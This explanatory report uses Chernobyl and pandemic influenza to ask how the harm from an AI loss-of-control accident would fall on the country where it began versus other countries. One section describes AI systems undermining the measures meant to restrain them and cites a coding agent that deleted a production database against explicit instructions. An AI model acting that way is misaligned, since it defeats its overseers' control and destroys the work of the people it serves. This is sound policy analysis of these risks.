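# Transboundary disasters whose harms fell hardest on the state of origin, and what they suggest about an AI accident

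## Which state is the origin, and how harm is compared between states

A transboundary disaster begins in one country and damages others, or threatens to. Some of the best known did most of their damage in the country where they began. The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe, but on most measures the Soviet Union suffered the worst harm. An accident with artificial intelligence might follow the same pattern, and it is not obvious whether rival states would still treat it as a common danger.

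*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) both rely on the claim that if people lose control of a sufficiently advanced AI system, every state is in danger, whichever one built it. How the harm is divided matters to this claim because a government that saw a rival's accident stay within the rival's borders could regard it as somebody else's problem, or even as an opportunity.

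### Territory, control and the company's home

The usual definition of the state of origin comes from *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a set of articles with commentary by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of lawyers that develops and codifies international law. The General Assembly took note of the articles, but they are not a treaty. They define the state of origin as the state in whose territory, or otherwise under whose jurisdiction or control, somebody plans or carries out the hazardous activity. Transboundary harm is harm to people, property or the environment in any other state, whether or not the two states share a border.

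The tests of territory, jurisdiction and control can identify different states as the origin. Where two states both have a claim to authority over an activity, the Commission usually gives priority to the one where it takes place. But if a foreign ship passing through coastal waters causes damage in another country, the duties fall on the state whose flag it flies, not on the coastal state. Control covers governments that run a place without legal title to it. The precedent is Namibia, where the International Court of Justice found South Africa's presence illegal in 1971 but still held it answerable for its actions there.

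If the ship's owner has its headquarters in a third country, one oil spill has three candidates for the state of origin: the state whose waters it happened in, the state whose flag the ship flew, and the home state of the company. The Commission's definition excludes the company's home state unless that state also has jurisdiction or control over the activity. People looking for someone to blame or sue still consider that state, so it needs its own label. At Bhopal in 1984, poisonous gas leaked in India from a plant whose majority owner was an American corporation, Union Carbide. India was the state of origin and the United States was the home state of the company.

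AI systems can have more candidates for the state of origin. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a paper on liability for AI damage that crosses borders, describes a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an openly available American model. If the chatbot gives false health information, the firm is easier to pursue under local law, and the law on the American company's share of the responsibility is unsettled. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists the places whose law might apply to an AI system: where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is based, and where the people it affects live. For an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions on computers and networks, each of these places could be in a different country.

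Control will often be a better guide than territory to the state of origin of an AI accident, because a developer in one country can run a system, and switch it off, on machines in another. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on states' duty to regulate AI, adopts wording from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that holds states responsible for activities that originate in their territory or under their "authority or effective control". If the activity originates in one state's territory but under another's control, an account of the accident has to name both states.

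The definition is also hard to apply to the older cases. The Commission had in mind activities that somebody plans or carries out, and an epidemic is not obviously one of those. Researchers do not even agree on which country the 1918 influenza began in. Whether harm counts as transboundary also depends on which year's borders are used. The Chernobyl reactor stood in Soviet Ukraine, so in 1986 the state of origin was the Soviet Union. Under today's borders it would be Ukraine, and the harm in Belarus and Russia would count as transboundary instead of domestic.

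A bystander state is any state other than the state of origin that had to decide how to react, whether or not the disaster harmed it. The Commission's term, "State likely to be affected", is narrower because it covers only states that run a risk of significant harm. A rival on another continent may face no such risk but still have to decide whether to send help, close its ports or express satisfaction at the disaster.

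### Measures of harm

Under the Commission's threshold, transboundary harm counts only if it is "significant", which the commentary explains as more than detectable but not necessarily serious or substantial. The threshold does not help in comparing one country's harm with another's. Four measures are in common use for that, and they often give conflicting results.

Total deaths are the simplest measure of harm. For epidemics, statisticians often prefer excess deaths, the number above what they would have expected over the same period without the epidemic. Deaths per head, usually given per 100,000 people, adjust for the size of the population. A country's share of all harm is its fraction of the world total. Cost relative to national income adjusts financial losses for the size of the economy.

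The official indicators for the Sendai Framework, the 2015 agreement in which UN member states set targets for reducing disaster losses, include the number of people injured or ill per 100,000 population (PreventionWeb, *Sendai Framework Indicators*). The headline indicator for economic loss is direct loss relative to global GDP. That suits a worldwide target, but dividing every country's loss by the same total does not change their ranking, so it doesn't show which countries could afford the loss. According to 2023 figures from the UN's disaster-risk office, UNDRR, North America had direct losses of $69.57 billion, about sixteen times Micronesia's $4.3 billion, but those losses were 0.23% of North America's GDP and 46.1% of Micronesia's.

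Measures of harm can diverge widely within a single disaster. Suppose that an accident kills 5,000 people in the state of origin, which has 10 million inhabitants, and 8,000 in a neighbour with 100 million, and that the neighbour is richer per head and loses twice as much money.

| | State of origin | Neighbour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population | 10 million | 100 million |
| Deaths | 5,000 | 8,000 |
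| Deaths per 100,000 people | 50 | 8 |
| Share of all deaths | 38% | 62% |
| Cost | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| National income | $200 billion | $4 trillion |
| Cost relative to national income | 10% | 1% |

The neighbour had most of the deaths and the larger total economic loss. But a person in the state of origin was about six times as likely to die, and the loss there was ten times as large relative to the economy. "The harm fell hardest on the state of origin" is therefore true here of rates but not of totals, and the phrase can mislead unless the writer says which is meant.

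The share is the least stable of the four measures because it depends on how far out one counts. Including another 10,000 deaths scattered among a billion people elsewhere, a rate of 1 per 100,000, lowers the state of origin's share from 38% to 22%, though the harm there is unchanged. This matters for any disaster whose effects are faint and very widespread. The answer can also depend on how states are labeled. If the firm that caused the accident had its headquarters in the neighboring state, the firm's home state lost more people than the state of origin did.

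A foreign government would look first at its own losses, which none of these measures quite captures. The neighbour has lost 8,000 people and will hardly be consoled by the higher death rate across the border. A distant rival with no deaths has no such reason for alarm, whatever the total. A state's own losses may predict its reaction better than the way the harm was divided. The two are easy to confuse because when nearly all the harm falls on the state of origin, other states have usually suffered little.

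### Direct harm and reaction harm

Direct harm is the death, illness and damage that the disaster itself causes. Reaction harm is the damage that comes from what people and governments do in response, such as trade bans, panic or reversals of policy. The International Law Commission drew a similar line when it limited its articles to "physical consequences". Those consequences must follow from the nature of the activity and "not from an intervening policy decision". A stockpile of weapons falls under the articles because it might blow up by accident. The possibility that a government will decide to use the weapons is a different matter and falls outside. (It is unclear whether damage done by software has the physical quality that this 2001 text requires.)

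Reaction harm is hard to separate in practice from the harm a disaster does directly. When a government moves hospital patients out of the path of a toxic cloud and some of them die on the road, those deaths are reaction harm, even if the evacuation saved more lives than it took. A count of excess deaths in an epidemic includes both people who died of the disease and people who died because they were afraid to go to a hospital.

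Reaction harm can also change how harm is divided between countries, because one government's decision often causes losses in another country. In the invented example, if the neighbour bans food imports from the state of origin, the state of origin's farmers lose $10 billion in exports, while the neighbour's shoppers pay $2 billion more for food. The state of origin's loss rises from 10% of national income to 15%, and the neighbour's from 1% to 1.05%. The disaster had already hit the state of origin harder per head, and the neighbour's ban widens the gap.

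### Degrees of loss of control

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. Researchers disagree about how bad the situation must be for the term to apply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, limits the term to cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it where there is "no clear path to regaining control", and includes both systems that actively undermine the measures meant to restrain them and people who passively cede control. Passive loss of control is hard to assign to a state of origin, since forty countries could slowly become dependent on AI at the same time. Experts also disagree about whether loss of control will happen. Some regard human extinction as a plausible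 outcome, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will detect the danger in time.

The most useful division by degree comes from Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official or consensus definitions of loss of control, and could put a rough economic cost on 12 of them, from $30 billion to $550 trillion. They then proposed three degrees:

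- Deviation causes limited harm and is easy to stop. One example is a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses, a threshold adapted from an American homeland-security risk assessment, and Stix and colleagues prefer not to call anything below it loss of control.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, but people do contain it in the end, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
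- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects everyone, as in human extinction. The other four scenarios belong here.

In principle, the degrees depend on severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). But Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both in their chart, so it cannot represent a scenario as brief but enormous, or as modest but impossible to stop. The three degrees are therefore more useful for describing harm than for measuring it.

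Strict loss of control harms every state by definition, even if events in a single country set it off, so the danger is shared. In bounded cases, it may not be. Stix and colleagues give the example of an AI system that escalates a military conflict into mutual bombing, where the devastation might stay within one region. The definition of bounded cases doesn't specify where the damage occurs. The cost estimates don't help much either. Most of the literature takes the United States as the default setting, and Stix and colleagues assumed an American location where a scenario was ambiguous. Each scenario has a single total, which nobody has split between the country of origin and the rest of the world. Tran treats exceeding the capacities of any single state as the defining feature of catastrophic AI harms, but a disaster can overwhelm a small country without hurting anyone outside it.

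A local accident can also harm other states through the response to it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes incidents where recovery is extremely costly from those where it is impossible, and sorts responses into three classes of severity. In the lowest class, closer monitoring and isolating the system may be enough. In the highest, governments might shut down power and production and accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. Gruetzemacher points out that an incident may occur in a single state while the system is entrenched globally, so that stopping it would require either coordination or violating other countries' sovereignty. A state with no victims could then face a demand to switch off its own data centres. Much of the harm in such a case would be reaction harm, and that state would have to decide whether to bear it.

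Since the scenarios do not settle who would suffer, people turn to history, and mostly to the same few disasters: Chernobyl, the 1918 influenza, COVID-19, Bhopal and a handful of other industrial accidents. These disasters are a poor sample because they became famous by killing many people or frightening people abroad, while accidents that a government contained early or managed to hide go uncited. We can't use them to work out how often harm stays within the state of origin, but we can use them to see how governments behaved once they knew, or thought they knew, where the harm had fallen.

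## How Chernobyl's harm was spread between countries

The reactor that exploded on 26 April 1986 was at Chernobyl, in the north of Soviet Ukraine, about 20 km from Belarus. It released radioactive material for about ten days, and the wind carried traces to nearly every country in the northern hemisphere. Most of the observable harm was in the Soviet Union. The Soviet share of the total harm could be anything from all of it to almost none, depending on whether one counts deaths from radiation sickness, cancers too few to detect, or the effects of coal smoke in countries that stopped building reactors.

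### From the reactor to the ground

*Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2011), by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR), is the fullest official account of where the radiation went. The public got most of its dose from two of the substances released, iodine-131 and caesium-137. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so it was dangerous only for some weeks. Caesium-137 takes 30 years to lose half, and it is still in the soil. UNSCEAR estimates that about 85 petabecquerels of caesium-137 escaped, an amount that undergoes 85 million billion atomic decays per second.

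How far a substance travelled depended on its form. Fragments of nuclear fuel were large and dense, and most fell within a few tens of kilometres. Some of the iodine was a gas, and caesium condensed onto dust and soot particles less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, which could travel thousands of kilometres. Fallout therefore decreased with distance, but unevenly, because the wind kept changing direction and rain washed caesium out of the air. Some villages near the border between Belarus and Russia, about 200 km away, had deposits as heavy as those close to the reactor. Rain on 28 and 29 April contaminated another large area around the Russian cities of Kaluga, Tula and Orel, 500 km from the reactor.

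About 40 of the 85 petabecquerels of caesium released, a little under half, fell in the Soviet Union. The rest fell on other countries and the sea. Sweden received about 5% of the total, according to *Cancer incidence in northern Sweden*. Of the Soviet portion, 40% fell in Belarus, 35% in Russia and 24% in Ukraine. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) repeats a popular figure of 70% for Belarus, which doesn't fit these measurements.

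Most of the caesium that fell outside the Soviet Union was spread thinly. Soviet officials classed land as contaminated if it had more than 37,000 becquerels of caesium-137 per square metre. By that threshold, UNSCEAR counts about 150,000 square kilometres of contaminated land in the Soviet Union and 45,000 in the rest of Europe. The Soviet Union therefore had more than three quarters of the contaminated land, even though less than half of the caesium fell there.

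### From the ground to people

Iodine reached people mainly through milk. It fell on pasture, cows ate the grass, and within about a day the iodine was in their milk. The body collects iodine in the thyroid, a gland in the neck, and young children had the highest doses because they drink more milk for their size. In northern Europe cows were still indoors in late April, so their milk contained very little. Many European governments kept fresh milk off the market, and Poland quickly gave out protective doses of iodine. In the Soviet Union, where the authorities were slow to tell people about the accident, many private farmers had no timely advice about milk. The average thyroid dose was 490 milligrays among people evacuated from the area, 16 across the three republics of Belarus, Ukraine and Russia (counting only its affected regions), and 1.3 in the rest of Europe. (The gray measures the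 radiation energy that tissue absorbs.)

Caesium exposed people for much longer, through food and radiation from the ground. Clay soils hold caesium tightly, while peat lets plants take it up, so food from two places with the same fallout could contain very different amounts of it. Doses also depended on diet. In Kozhany, a Russian village beside a contaminated lake, adults who often ate lake fish received about 1.8 millisieverts a year from their food, and those who ate none received about 0.3. The sievert measures the dose to the whole body, weighted for the damage that different kinds of radiation do. Natural background radiation gives people about 2.4 millisieverts a year.

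The collective dose is the sum of everyone's dose in a population, measured in person-sieverts. UNSCEAR estimated it for the main groups up to 2005, and the shares in the last column are calculated from its totals.

| Group | People | Average dose (millisieverts) | Collective dose (person-sieverts) | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers in the recovery operation | 530,000 | 117 | 61,200 | 19% |
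| Evacuees | 115,000 | 31 | 3,600 | 1% |
| Residents of Belarus, Ukraine and 19 Russian regions | 98 million | 1.3 | 125,000 | 39% |
| Residents of most other European countries | 500 million | 0.3 | 130,000 | 41% |

The rest of Europe received slightly more of the collective dose than the 98 million residents of the three republics, but only because it had 500 million people. The average person there got 0.3 millisieverts in twenty years, about as much as natural background radiation gives in six or seven weeks. The average recovery worker got roughly 400 times as much. These figures slightly understate the Soviet share, because they count the Baltic republics and Moldova, which were Soviet in 1986, as other European countries.

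### Illness that doctors could attribute to radiation

Doctors confirmed radiation sickness in 134 plant staff and emergency workers who had been at the site, 28 of whom died within four months. Two other workers died of injuries immediately after the explosion. Nobody among the general public developed radiation sickness, so by this measure the Soviet Union bore all of the harm.

Thyroid cancer was the main illness among the public. UNSCEAR counted more than 6,000 cases by 2005 among people in the three republics who had been under 18 at the time of the accident, and 15 of those patients had died. According to UN News' *One in four thyroid cancer cases registered near Chernobyl site*, the committee raised the count in 2018 to about 20,000 cases between 1991 and 2015, and judged that radiation had probably caused a quarter of them, which would be about 5,000. A handbook from Japan's Ministry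 of the Environment (2013, since updated) applies the quarter only to children from the most contaminated areas, so 5,000 may be too high.

The other three quarters of the cancers would have occurred anyway. Thyroid cancer becomes more common with age, and people who were children in 1986 were growing up. Doctors were also screening them with ultrasound, which finds small tumours that would otherwise go unnoticed. Thyroid cancer rose steeply among children born before the accident but not among those born afterwards, which is the best evidence that radiation caused many of the early cases.

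Increases in cancers other than thyroid cancer are much harder to detect. *Cancers after Chornobyl* reports on a Ukrainian group of 360,700 people from contaminated parts of the Zhytomyr and Kyiv regions. Between 1990 and 2016 they had 450 thyroid cancers, compared with an expected 347.5, but no overall excess of solid cancers. UNSCEAR found signs of extra leukaemia among the recovery workers with higher doses, but did not consider them conclusive.

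Studies outside the Soviet Union have mostly found no link between the fallout and cancer. One Finnish study, summarised in *Cancer Incidence of Finnish Sami*, sorted 2.1 million people into four groups by fallout dose and compared their cancers in 1981–1985 with those in 1988–2007. The rates did not differ systematically between the groups. *Childhood leukaemia in Europe after Chernobyl* (Parkin, Clayton and colleagues, 1996) used cancer registries across the continent. It found that childhood leukaemia rose slightly up to 1991, but the rise was unrelated to where the fallout was heaviest.

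### The dispute over very small doses

These null results don't settle how many people the fallout killed, because the expected effect was too small for the studies to detect. Researchers usually estimate the number with the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, down to zero. Radiation protection agencies commonly use a figure of about 5% extra risk of fatal cancer per sievert. On that assumption, the extra risk was about 1 in 170 for a recovery worker with the average dose, about 1 in 16,000 for an average resident of the three republics, and about 1 in 77,000 for an average person in the rest of Europe.

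Multiplying those risks by the populations gives about 16,000 deaths, including 6,500 in the rest of Europe. About 100 million of the 500 million people there can expect to die of cancer from other causes, so no study could detect 6,500 extra deaths spread over decades.

The best-known projections of deaths use the same kind of model and differ mainly in whom they include. The Chernobyl Forum, made up of eight UN bodies and the three governments, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the roughly 600,000 people with the highest doses. The World Health Organization added the other residents of the contaminated areas and projected about 9,000. In 2006, Cardis and colleagues covered most of Europe and projected about 16,000 deaths by 2065, with an uncertainty range of 6,700 to 38,000. Each larger total adds people with smaller doses, so it depends more heavily on the assumption that small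 doses are harmful.

UNSCEAR refuses to make projections of this kind for people who received low doses. There is reasonable evidence, mostly from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, that doses above about 100 millisieverts cause cancer when people receive them quickly. Below that, the evidence is not conclusive, and scientists have proposed alternatives to the straight line in which small doses are disproportionately harmful, harmless or even slightly beneficial. The bomb survivors also received their doses in an instant, while most people exposed by Chernobyl received theirs over years. UNSCEAR also worries that people would mistake projected deaths for identifiable victims like the 28 emergency workers.

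Supporters of the linear model reply that it predicts too few cancers to detect at such doses. If a tumour can begin with damage to a single cell, there is also no obvious dose at which the risk should vanish. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?* applies the model to UNSCEAR's own collective doses, including those for the rest of Europe. UNSCEAR accepts the model as a cautious rule for setting safety limits but objects to using it to count deaths.

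The estimated split of Chernobyl's cancer deaths between countries depends largely on the model used. The linear model, which assumes that risk is proportional to dose even at very low doses, puts about 41% of them outside Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. If doses below about 30 millisieverts over twenty years do no harm, nearly all the deaths are among the recovery workers and the most exposed residents of the Soviet Union. The linear model seems the more sensible default, since nobody has demonstrated a safe threshold, but the 6,500 deaths it implies outside the three republics are a calculation, and foreign governments could not have detected them in their own hospital records.

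### The Soviet Union, Ukraine and Belarus

The case that Chernobyl fell hardest on its state of origin is strongest if that state is the Soviet Union. Its people suffered all the radiation sickness and all the thyroid cancer that researchers have linked to the accident, and they received more than half of the collective dose. Soviet authorities evacuated 115,000 people in 1986 and later resettled another 220,000. The emergency response and clean-up cost about $68 billion in 2019 prices, according to Makarin and colleagues.

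Under today's borders, Belarus appears to have been hit harder than Ukraine, where the plant stands. Ukraine received about 11% of all the caesium released, against about 19% for Belarus and 16% for Russia. Ukraine had the largest collective thyroid dose, 60% of the total for the three republics, but its population was also the largest, and the average thyroid dose in Belarus was about three times as high. Almost a quarter of Belarusian territory counted as contaminated in 1986. Belarus spent 22% of its national budget on the consequences in 1991, the year the Soviet Union broke up, and 6% in 2002. Ukraine was still spending between 5% and 7% of its government budget on Chernobyl about two decades after the accident.

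If Ukraine is the state of origin, Chernobyl did more harm per head in neighbouring Belarus than in the state of origin. If control decides the matter, as it does for a foreign ship, the state of origin was the Soviet Union, whose government in Moscow ran the nuclear industry. The Soviet Union is the right unit for judging how governments behaved in 1986, because Ukraine and Belarus could not act independently, but not for assessing the costs after 1991, because Belarus and Ukraine then had to pay for a disaster that had happened under another government.

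Some of the harm in the three republics came from fear. The Chernobyl Forum found more depression, anxiety and unexplained physical symptoms among exposed people than in comparison groups, but it could not separate the effects of fear of radiation from those of the Soviet collapse, poverty and distrust of government. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a survey of Ukrainians twenty years after the accident, in which an extra radiation dose equal to one year of natural background radiation was associated with lower life satisfaction. A dose that small is very unlikely to make anyone ill, so worry is a more plausible explanation than radiation.

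### Harm in other countries

Farmers and herders abroad had some of the clearest losses. The British government restricted sales from nearly 10,000 farms with more than 4 million sheep, and some restrictions lasted until 2012, 26 years after the accident. Upland sheep often graze on poor, peaty soils, which readily pass caesium to plants. In Scandinavia and Germany, reindeer, game and wild mushrooms had some of the highest caesium levels anywhere, and restrictions on eating fish from some lakes helped to lower doses.

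Chernobyl's fallout may have harmed the schooling of some children in Sweden. Almond, Edlund and Palme (2009) compared children who were in the womb at the time of the accident with slightly older and younger children, in parts of Sweden with more and less fallout. Those exposed before birth in the high-fallout areas did worse at secondary school, particularly in mathematics, although the economists found no matching damage to their health. They also compared siblings, which makes family differences a less likely explanation. The mothers' anxiety during pregnancy could still explain the result, and radiation specialists usually consider doses as low as Sweden's harmless. If radiation did cause the effect, most estimates of harm outside the Soviet Union leave out an important part of that harm.

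Estimates of abortions are less certain. Greek epidemiologists estimated from a dip in births in January 1987 that fear of birth defects led about 2,500 women in Greece to end pregnancies they would otherwise have continued. Totals of 100,000 or more for western Europe have since circulated on weaker evidence. Swedish researchers found no rise in abortions that they could attribute to the accident. If the Greek estimate is right, fear of the fallout ended many more pregnancies in Greece than the fallout itself could have harmed.

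### Reactors that nobody built

Chernobyl also turned many voters against nuclear power. Mehic (2023), in *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents*, compared caesium fallout in each Swedish municipality with election results, adjusting for local opinion on nuclear power before the accident. The Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988, did better where the fallout was heavier. Opposition to nuclear energy also grew there, mostly among people who followed the local media closely.

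Makarin and colleagues looked for the same change in all 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear power plant. After allowing for each country's own trend, they found that growth in the number of operating reactors fell after 1986 by about one reactor a year in the average democracy, compared with 0.3 a year in other countries. Democracies had about four fifths of the world's reactors in 1985, so their slowdown had the largest effect on the world total.

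Part of their explanation is that fossil fuel interests used the accident against nuclear power. In the United States, donations from oil, gas and coal companies were associated with anti-nuclear votes in Congress after Chernobyl but not before it. These donations also rose by about 40% relative to those of other firms in the 1986 election cycle, though that estimate is only weakly significant. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by the miners' unions gave more speeches against nuclear power after the accident, while other members increased theirs much less. The sponsored members did not talk more about health in general, so a sudden concern for public safety is unlikely to explain the increase.

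Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown in reactor construction after Chernobyl left the world with 389 fewer reactors and that coal and gas made up the difference. They estimate that the resulting air pollution took about 318 million years of life from people in democracies, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain. They warn against taking the total literally, and they could not estimate the benefit of the accidents avoided by having fewer reactors, though utilities also kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and those reactors had more incidents.

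The estimate of 318 million is probably far too high. American utilities had stopped ordering new reactors by the end of the 1970s, so a slowdown there was already coming before Chernobyl. Reactors also take many years to build, so the drop in openings right after 1986 must partly reflect earlier decisions. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributes the drop to longer construction delays in democracies. Such delays would explain an immediate effect on plants already under construction, but not the lack of new orders before the accident.

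The total also looks too high when compared with a separate estimate. According to Scientific American, the US National Research Council calculated in 2010 that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants would have caused thousands of extra deaths a year. Even 10,000 deaths a year, with 15 years of life lost per death, would be 150,000 life-years. The American figure from Makarin and colleagues averages 3.7 million life-years a year, about 25 times as many, but the number of missing reactors cannot be 25 times the existing fleet. Either air pollution is far deadlier than the council assumed, or Makarin and colleagues' figure is too high by a factor of ten or more.

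But even a twentieth of that estimate would be about 16 million life-years, compared with 240,000 for the linear model's 16,000 cancer deaths at 15 years each. So the decision to build fewer reactors could easily have led to a greater loss of life than the radiation did, even if Chernobyl was only one of several causes of that decision. By this estimate, the United States had the largest share of the loss, though it got hardly any of the fallout, and the loss there came from choices Americans made themselves.

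## Why the toll of the 1918 influenza and COVID-19 did not follow their origin

Radioactive fallout is a fixed quantity, so the caesium from Chernobyl that fell on Sweden could not also fall on Belarus. An infectious disease multiplies in every place it reaches, so a country that imports a few cases can end up with far more deaths than the country they came from. That happened in the COVID-19 pandemic and very probably in the 1918 influenza pandemic, although researchers still disagree about where the latter began. SARS, which a related coronavirus caused in 2002 and 2003, killed mostly near its place of origin because health workers stopped it from multiplying elsewhere.

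### What an epidemic's toll depends on

The number of people an epidemic kills in a country is the product of three numbers:

deaths = population × share infected × fatality rate

The fatality rate here is the fraction of infected people who die. It is lower than the fraction of diagnosed patients who die, because many people with mild infections never see a doctor.

Suppose a disease breaks out in a state of 50 million people, which stops it when 1% of them have caught it. Of those 500,000 people, 1% die, which is 5,000 deaths. Travellers carry the disease to another state of 50 million, where 40% of the population catches it. Doctors there have learned from the earlier outbreak, so only 0.5% of the 20 million people infected die, but that is 100,000 deaths. The state of origin has a twentieth as many deaths, even though its fatality rate is twice as high.

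The share infected depends mainly on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. In the simplest model, people mix evenly and do not change their behaviour. The share z who have caught the disease by the end of the epidemic then satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

In the standard final-size equation, an R of 1.3 leads to 42% of the population being infected, and an R of 2.5 leads to 89%. The equation does not include the number of cases a country started with. Extra early cases only make the epidemic arrive sooner. If cases double every three days, a country that starts with one case is about a month behind one that starts with a thousand. When R is below 1, an outbreak dies out. At 0.9, one imported case leads to ten cases on average, counting the traveller.

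Being far from the origin gives a country time, which helps if hospitals use it to learn how to treat patients or if the delay is long enough for a vaccine to be developed. Income also affects the fatality rate through nutrition, crowding and access to care.

Age also affects the risk of death, but not always in the same way. COVID-19 was roughly ten times as deadly for a person of 75 as for one of 55. In 1918 the death rate had a sharp peak among people of about 28. Worobey, Cox and Gill (2019), in *The origins of the great pandemic*, attribute the peak to the first influenza virus those people were exposed to as children, which was probably of a different type and left their immune systems badly prepared for the 1918 virus. On that theory, a country's toll in 1918 depended partly on which viruses had circulated there thirty years earlier.

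### Kansas, Étaples or China

The 1918 pandemic became known as Spanish influenza because Spain, a neutral country without wartime censorship, reported its cases openly. Few researchers think it began there. The main proposed origins are Kansas, a British army camp in northern France, and China.

The historian John Barry argued that the 1918 influenza pandemic began in Kansas. Loring Miner, a country doctor in Haskell County, reported unusually dangerous influenza there in early 1918. A large outbreak followed in March at Camp Funston, an army camp a few hundred miles away, and troop ships could have carried the virus from America to France. As late as 2018, *Back to the Future*, a review of research on the pandemic, described an origin in the American Midwest as the general consensus.

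Epidemiologists led by Olson found in 2005 that influenza was already killing unusual numbers of young adults in New York City by February 1918, before the outbreak at Camp Funston, Kansas. Camp Funston therefore was not the first large outbreak, but the virus could still have originated in North America. Worobey, Cox and Gill point out that most of the virus's bird-like genes appear to come from the Western Hemisphere and that the virus probably took shape in or around 1915, though they describe the genetic evidence as "by no means conclusive". The United States had an exceptionally severe influenza season in the winter of 1915–16.

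The French candidate for the origin of the 1918 pandemic is Étaples, on the Channel coast, where the British army had about 20,000 hospital beds. According to *Death from 1918 pandemic influenza during the First World War*, the camp was crowded with soldiers and close to wild birds, pigs and poultry, which can all carry influenza. In February and March 1917, three army doctors there autopsied 156 consecutive patients who had died of disease. In 45.5% of them, the airways were full of pus, a condition the doctors called purulent bronchitis. Many of the dead had bluish faces from lack of oxygen, which became the best-known sign of fatal influenza a year later.

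Gill and Oxford (2026), in *The ‘Spanish’ influenza pandemic*, have added evidence from the army's files. They sampled soldiers who died of disease between October 1916 and May 1917 at Rouen, a hundred miles from Étaples. Of the 154 men whose cause of death they could establish, 63 had died of a similar respiratory illness. The weekly deaths rose and fell as they would in an epidemic.

Critics object that nobody recorded an outbreak among French civilians living beside the camps. Gill and Oxford reply that a bird virus new to humans tends to grow deep in the lungs, so it can kill without spreading easily, as H5N1 bird influenza has done. They also suggest that Harvard volunteers who sailed home from a hospital at Étaples during the outbreak could have carried the virus to New York, and that it could then have become more contagious in crowded American training camps.

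This account is coherent, but nobody has found the virus in tissue from 1917. A family still has slides from the Étaples autopsies, but researchers cannot yet open them without destroying the samples. Douglas Gill, who worked on both papers, had also concluded with Worobey and Cox in 2019 that even genuine early cases in France would not show that the virus first arose there.

If Gill and Oxford are right, the place of origin suffered very little at first. They estimate that over 40% of patients died, but so few people caught the disease that deaths in these hospitals never exceeded about one a day. By October 1918 only about 5% of patients were dying, but the virus was killing millions because it could spread.

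The argument that the 1918 influenza originated in China starts from how few people seem to have died there. Langford (2005), in *Did the 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic Originate in China?*, found that influenza was widespread there in 1918–19 but mild in many places. He inferred that many Chinese people had already been exposed to the virus or a closely related one and were partly immune. The historian Humphries connected the pandemic with the Chinese labourers Britain recruited for the war (reported in National Geographic, 2014). Tens of thousands of them crossed Canada on the way to France.

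*No evidence of 1918 influenza pandemic origin in Chinese laborers/soldiers in France* (Shanks, 2016) used British and French death records to test the theory that Chinese labourers brought the lethal virus to France. Deaths among Britain's Chinese labourers peaked a week later than in the rest of the British force. Among Chinese and Southeast Asian men serving with the French, they peaked two months later than among French naval recruits. If the labourers had brought the virus, their deaths should have come early.

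Shanks concedes that death records cannot reveal an earlier virus that killed hardly anyone, so a mild form could still have been imported. Worobey, Cox and Gill doubt even that, because infected men crossing Canada would probably have started outbreaks on the way. Langford's inference is also poorly supported, since he had statistics only for Hong Kong and Shanghai. The best current evidence, from the virus's genes, supports a North American origin, but it isn't strong enough to settle the matter.

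### Where the 1918 influenza killed most

None of the proposed origins had a death rate close to the worst. Murray and colleagues (2006), in *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, compared deaths in the pandemic years with deaths in the years before and after, using countries with good death registers. The rates differed more than thirtyfold, from 0.2% of the population in Denmark to 7.8% in central India, according to Minkel in *A Flu Pandemic Today Could Kill As Many As 80 Million People*. Some of the other rates in this table come from separate studies, and the figures for the United States and India are rough divisions of deaths by population.

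| Place | Share of the population that died |
| --- | --- |
| Denmark | 0.2% |
| United States | about 0.5% |
| New Zealand | 0.7% |
| India as a whole | nearly 5% |
| Central India | 7.8% |
| Nauru | 16% |
| Western Samoa | 19–22% |

The 1918 influenza killed more than 500,000 people in the United States and about 14 million in India, yet nobody has seriously proposed India or Samoa as the origin. A similar comparison for China is impossible because nobody kept adequate national records.

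Murray and colleagues found that income per head explained a large fraction of the differences in mortality. They applied the 1918–20 death rates to the world's 2004 population and estimated that a similar virus would kill 62 million people, 96% of them in the developing world. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson thought this estimate might be too optimistic, because wealth might protect rich countries less than the model implied, and HIV and malaria could make people in poor countries more vulnerable than their grandparents were.

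Income also predicts death rates less well within a single place. According to *Pathogenic Responses among Young Adults during the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, influenza killed 12% of the Chamorro people on Saipan and 0.4% of the Caroline Islanders there. In New Zealand it killed 4.2% of Māori and 0.5% of Europeans. Soldiers on American troop ships fell ill about as often as the permanent crew but were much more likely to die. Poverty may explain part of the gap in New Zealand, but it seems unlikely to explain the gap on the ships. Differences in earlier exposure to other infections are a more likely reason, though nobody can test this directly.

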